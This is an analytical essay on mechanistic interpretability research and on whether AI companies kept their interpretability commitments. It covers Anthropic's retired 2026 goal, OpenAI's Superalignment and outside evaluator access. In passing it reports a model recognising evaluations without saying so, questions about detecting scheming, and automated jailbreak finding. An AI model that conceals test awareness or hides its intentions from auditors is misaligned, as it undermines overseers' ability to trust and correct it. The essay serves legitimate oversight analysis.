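Amodei's main argument for looking inside models is that behaviour can't be trusted as evidence about deception. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Earlier, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had proposed working towards a fuller understanding of models by dealing with superposition first, as the foundation, and with the scale of large models later.

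In 2025 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepted that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argued that interpretability's are just as serious. Its tools miss things, researchers have no correct answers to check their results against, and a capable model might learn to organise its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubted that any current method was. By "highly reliable" Nanda meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which is far above the reliability of the scanner in the example.

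Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because even a weak signal is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. This reasoning is sound, but whether the mistakes do differ needs evidence for each tool. In AuditBench, behavioural methods found most of what the internal tools found. However, Anthropic's tools revealed that Claude Mythos Preview recognised some tests without saying so in its written output. Nanda also qualified the forecast, admitting that nobody can predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

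DeepMind's team made the change in priorities official in December 2025, calling its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses a specific safety problem, finds a measurable task that represents it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers understood very little of how the model recognised tests, and the method that worked best used a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of investment in them.

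In the discussion that followed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that planning for results within ten years steers researchers away from such discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. The objection is weakened by the fact that DeepMind's team still allows exploratory projects. But the team aims to limit them to two weeks before asking for a task that confirms the finding, which is very little time for a fundamental discovery. DeepMind's approach is sensible for one team but would be risky if the whole field adopted it.

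Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. A large model takes up terabytes, so they think any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They describe the returns on more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind, for example, spent months finding the components that its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla uses for a single task, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

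Their strongest point is about rare cases, such as the one-in-a-million prompt. The weather comparison is weaker. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have reliable laws for pressure and temperature, and many mechanistic researchers are looking for equivalent laws for neural networks. The argument about size assumes that someone needs to explain the whole model at once, but an auditor might need to answer only one question about it.

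Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons that represent broad properties such as honesty, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. The success with Sonnet 4.5 came after their article and weakens the claim that research on model internals has produced nothing. But that work used a method much closer to theirs than to circuit tracing. Their approach also leaves things out, so it has the same problem with rare cases.

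Gao gives two arguments for the ambitious aim. First, understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to replacing occasional printed messages from a faulty program with a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step. Second, people who know why a safeguard works can better judge whether it will work on the next model. Pragmatic researchers should take this second argument seriously, because a direction that suppresses evaluation awareness in one model might fail in its successor without warning.

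Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour in GPT-2 small with more than two dozen whole attention heads. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen much smaller components for behaviours of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. Gao's next target is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which is far less capable than the models companies now release.

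According to a reply to Gao's essay, complete understanding may be impossible even in principle. To be certain of one answer about a model, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would require accounting for the whole model. On this view, if Gao would accept a well-supported answer instead, the ambitious aim starts to look like the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to the word "fully", but it does not refute Gao's second argument, because partial knowledge of why a safeguard works can still help predict when it will fail.

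### Guarantees for the worst case

Greenspan and colleagues propose adapting renormalisation, a framework from physics, to deal with what an explanation of a neural network leaves out. Physicists use it for questions about when small details can be ignored, much as they can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Researchers would simplify a model in stages and calculate a limit on how much the discarded details could affect its behaviour. An auditor could then use a short explanation and know how wrong it might be.

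This approach addresses the right problem, but so far it is a research plan. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics", but have not yet established which details of a network can safely be averaged away. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because molecules do not coordinate to change a gas's pressure, whereas an attacker can search for the one prompt on which a discarded detail matters. A useful limit would therefore have to hold for every possible prompt, including those no one would write by accident.

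In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and treat both the ambitious and the pragmatic programmes as active. They did not poll researchers, so the survey can't show how many favour each programme. They consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using these methods. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Even if they are right, interpretability may not be enough.

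The two camps differ less than one would expect from their names. DeepMind's team does not want ambitious work to stop and sees it as one bet among several, while Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

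## Have the companies kept their promises?

Few of the companies' promises about interpretability were specific enough to check, and the record on those few is mixed. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its 2023 plan within a year. Anthropic set an interpretability goal for 1 October 2026 and retired it 18 days after the deadline without declaring it complete. Its larger goal for 2027 is still open.

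| Promise | What happened | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2018: explainable AI for important decisions | IBM released free explanation tools | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Google, 2018: "relevant explanations" | Google sold explanation tools, then dropped the promise in 2025 | Outsiders could never tell |
| Facebook (Meta), 2021, and Amazon: transparency or explainability as an area of work | Amazon released an explanation tool | Too broad to judge |
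| Microsoft, 2022: systems that the people who make or face decisions can understand | Product teams evaluate themselves | Outsiders cannot tell |
| White House commitments, 2023: research on interpretability | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal | Yes, by those three |
| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core problems of alignment by mid-2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Abandoned in its original form |
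| Anthropic, February 2026: useful evidence from interpretability by 1 October | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2026: monitorability results in system cards | OpenAI reported them for GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for that model |
| Amodei, 2025: reliable detection of most model problems by 2027 | No published detection rate | Not yet due, on the generous reading |

### Promises that asked for little

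The explanation tools went mainly to business customers. A bank can use one to debug its model without telling a refused applicant anything, so a tool's existence is weak evidence that anyone received an explanation. To find out whether IBM kept its promise, someone would have to review its customers' important decisions one by one. Microsoft's promise would be much easier to check if the company published its product teams' evaluations.

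Google, OpenAI and Anthropic easily kept their 2023 research pledge, with work such as Google's Gemma Scope 2, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and Anthropic's circuit tracing. Google and Anthropic had published interpretability research before they made the pledge, so it may have changed nothing. The pledge was loose enough that Google DeepMind did not break it by giving sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025.

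OpenAI made a modest but firm promise to report monitorability, and kept it in September 2026 even though the results for GPT-6 Astra were bad. It is easier to promise to publish a measurement than to promise a good result, and readers learned more from this measurement than from any of the early principles.

### Anthropic's goal for October 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "forcing function", meaning that public deadlines should push its departments to work together. One goal was to use interpretability alongside behavioural tests to assess whether Anthropic's models follow Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants them to behave.

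Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the full wording of the goal. The company aimed to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", with a target date of 1 October. It had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, and warned that applying these techniques to a new frontier model could take longer than the time available before release. It also intended to thoroughly challenge its own arguments that its models were aligned, probably by building misaligned models designed to defeat the assessment.

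This wording was better than Amodei's "most model problems" because it compared interpretability with an alternative. A tool that only confirmed what testers could already see in transcripts would not count. But Anthropic did not define "meaningful", and it promised only to aim for this standard. A firmer promise might have required auditors with both internal tools and the best behavioural tools to find at least ten more planted flaws in every hundred than auditors with the behavioural tools alone.

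On 19 October Anthropic took the goal off its roadmap and labelled it "retired". It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It said it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked a sample of training data against the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and ended the routine checks.

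The statement about system cards doesn't quite answer the question, because a card can include plenty of interpretability evidence that adds nothing to the behavioural tests. The cards themselves are better evidence for Anthropic than its own summary. In April, its tools showed that Claude Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested without writing this down, which nobody could have learned from the transcripts alone. But agents in AuditBench found more planted flaws with the best behavioural tools than with any tool that examined the model's internals. Anthropic probably did get some meaningful signal, but by its own admission it fell short on red-teaming.

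Anthropic removed another goal on the same day and labelled that one "completed". It had promised to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, each tested against three generations of its filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

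Anthropic also ran that comparison itself, so outsiders still have to trust its figures, but they know what result would have counted as failure. The jailbreak goal was also a research problem, and Anthropic was only moderately confident about it, so uncertainty about the research does not explain why the interpretability goal had no comparable test.

Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic reported about the retired goal by reading the constitution and looking for interpretability evidence in the system cards. But they can't tell whether the interpretability results arrived in time to influence each release, or how much red-teaming Anthropic had intended, since the public goal gave no amount. Anthropic also redacts the public roadmap and shares the complete version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

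Anthropic has not replaced the interpretability goal it retired. It says it is reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment, and the only firm commitment left in that part of the roadmap is to keep the public constitution up to date. The other parts, on security, misuse, monitoring of the company's own AI development, and policy, still have dated goals. In the same document, Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't execute them. It gives a different reason for retiring this one, but the roadmap no longer has a deadline for interpretability work. That is odd timing, since Anthropic also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

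### The goal for 2027

In early December 2026 Anthropic had either less than four weeks or almost 13 months left, depending on how one reads "by 2027".

Amodei has since become more worried about how fast capabilities are improving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the areas he thought would benefit from the time. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also conceded in the essay that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people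 lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

Reliably detecting most problems may be possible even if only a tiny fraction of a model is understood. A probe, for example, can detect harmful requests even if nobody understands the rest of the network. But showing that detection is reliable requires measuring how often it succeeds, and the rates measured so far are not close to reliable. In AuditBench, agents with tools for inspecting a model's internals succeeded on average in fewer than half their runs, even on the models whose flaws were easiest to find. Anthropic may have better tools, which it could show by publishing results for flaws that its auditors did not know about beforehand.

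### What became of Superalignment

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan, ending the dedicated effort it had promised. The company has continued to do relevant research, including the weight-sparse transformers and the evaluations of monitorability.

Outsiders cannot audit OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power, even though it sounds like the most measurable promise any of these companies made. They would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is undisclosed, and how much of it went to alignment each year.

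Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. This was the company's own measurement, published in September 2026. Monitoring is different from interpretability research and could include a second model that only reads transcripts, so the figure doesn't show how much computing Anthropic devotes to understanding its models. Nor is it comparable to OpenAI's 20%, because the two companies did not promise the same thing.

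### Why the companies fall short

Much of the gap exists because nobody knows how to do what the companies hoped to do. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2026, described mechanistic interpretability as very far from solved and added that even the pioneers of its breakthroughs would not claim otherwise. An unusually hopeful essay by one of those pioneers, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, prompted the piece. Cammarata argued that neural networks look opaque largely because researchers have used bad tools and too little imagination.

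Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes Cammarata's main example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a case of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He then used AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. About 70% appeared to have one main meaning. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

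With a sample of 500, chance would rarely move the 70% by more than about four percentage points. The accuracy of the labels is much less certain, because a loose enough label, such as "pointy", can cover many things. The two percentages also may not measure the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that guaranteeing a complete picture will still be hard, since a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Nobody yet knows whether the approach works on the millions of neurons in a frontier model. If it does, it could do more for the 2027 goal than any change in company policy.

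Release schedules make the research problem worse. Under the retired goal, Anthropic allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, to approve temporary internal use of a new model before its audit was complete. Anthropic expected the officer would usually approve this, provided the audit followed within a reasonable time. Staff could therefore rely on a model for important work while researchers were still examining it.

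Competitors add to the pressure. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week it holds back. OpenAI said in a 2025 update to its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Companies do sometimes accept delay. For example, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But it used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests, which take much less time than working out fully how the model works.

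Interpretability researchers may also have less time to study each model. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Interpretability researchers would have to speed up by as much to keep pace. They may be able to, since METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, which they can use too.

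Secrecy also affected METR's report. Its researchers had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, but the company's redactions limited how precisely they could present their estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the company redacted details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other companies how to go faster.

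The second reason is a genuine safety concern, but readers can't tell which reason applied to which deletion. They have the same problem with evidence from a model's internals. A company might withhold a finding because attackers could use it, because rivals could use it, or because it looks bad, and readers couldn't tell which from the published document.

Independent researchers cannot fill such gaps by repeating the work, because they do not have the weights of Claude, GPT-6 Astra or the commercial Gemini models. They depend on what the developers choose to report. Amodei conceded in September that, even in reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

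### Evaluators inside the company

As a remedy, Amodei proposed letting outsiders work inside the companies, and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

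METR had already tried a more limited arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. With this access, an outside group could compare several developers, but a chain of thought is text that a model writes and may not show how the model reached its answer.

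Anthropic's closer arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents it as a way to be accountable for information the company cannot publish because malicious people could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

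Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

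Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, meaning its components and how they connect. The lack of access to the architecture matters most for interpretability, because tracing a circuit requires knowing what the parts are. METR may be able to read the output of Anthropic's internal tools, but without the architecture it would struggle to rebuild them or find out what they miss.

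Anthropic's terms for METR are better than those it and OpenAI first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the original commitment excellent but argued that the companies are not delivering the full access it promised, largely because they have intellectual property to hide. The exclusion of model architecture supports this criticism.

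The comparison with banking also makes these evaluations look more independent than they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor. METR has some protection against this conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. But a company that disliked its findings could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

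In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, since keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. He suggested judging the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. This seems a fair test, though six people who can freely choose what to examine can still deter a company from misreporting, because it won't know in advance where they will look.

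Other companies have supported the idea to different degrees. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the direction was correct. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators, according to Ghaffary. Of these three, only Altman made a commitment that others could later hold his company to. Anthropic wants governments to support such access, and has promised in its roadmap to propose by 15 December how to fund evaluators, what they should see and how to protect their independence.

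METR's staff could settle several questions about interpretability that readers of a system card cannot. They could compare all the transcripts that Anthropic's internal tools flagged before a release with the few it published, and check whether the results arrived before the decision to release. They could also run a blind test with planted flaws, comparing how many Anthropic's auditors found with and without the internal tools. That would have directly tested the goal for October, but Anthropic retired the goal four days after announcing METR's access.
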